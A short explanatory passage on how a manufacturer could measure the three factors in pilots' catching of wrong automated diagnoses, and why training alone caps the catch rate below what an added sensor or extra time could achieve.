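A manufacturer could measure each of the three figures separately. Engineers can find the first by comparing wrong diagnoses with the readings on the pilots' displays. Measuring the second requires crews who don't know that the advice will be wrong, and measuring the third requires a realistic time limit. If pilots noticed 90% of the visible errors instead of 70%, the overall rate would rise to about 73%. Further training could not raise it above 81%, because some errors would not show on the displays and some pilots would notice too late. To do better, the manufacturer would have to add an independent sensor or give the crew more time before the shutdown takes effect.
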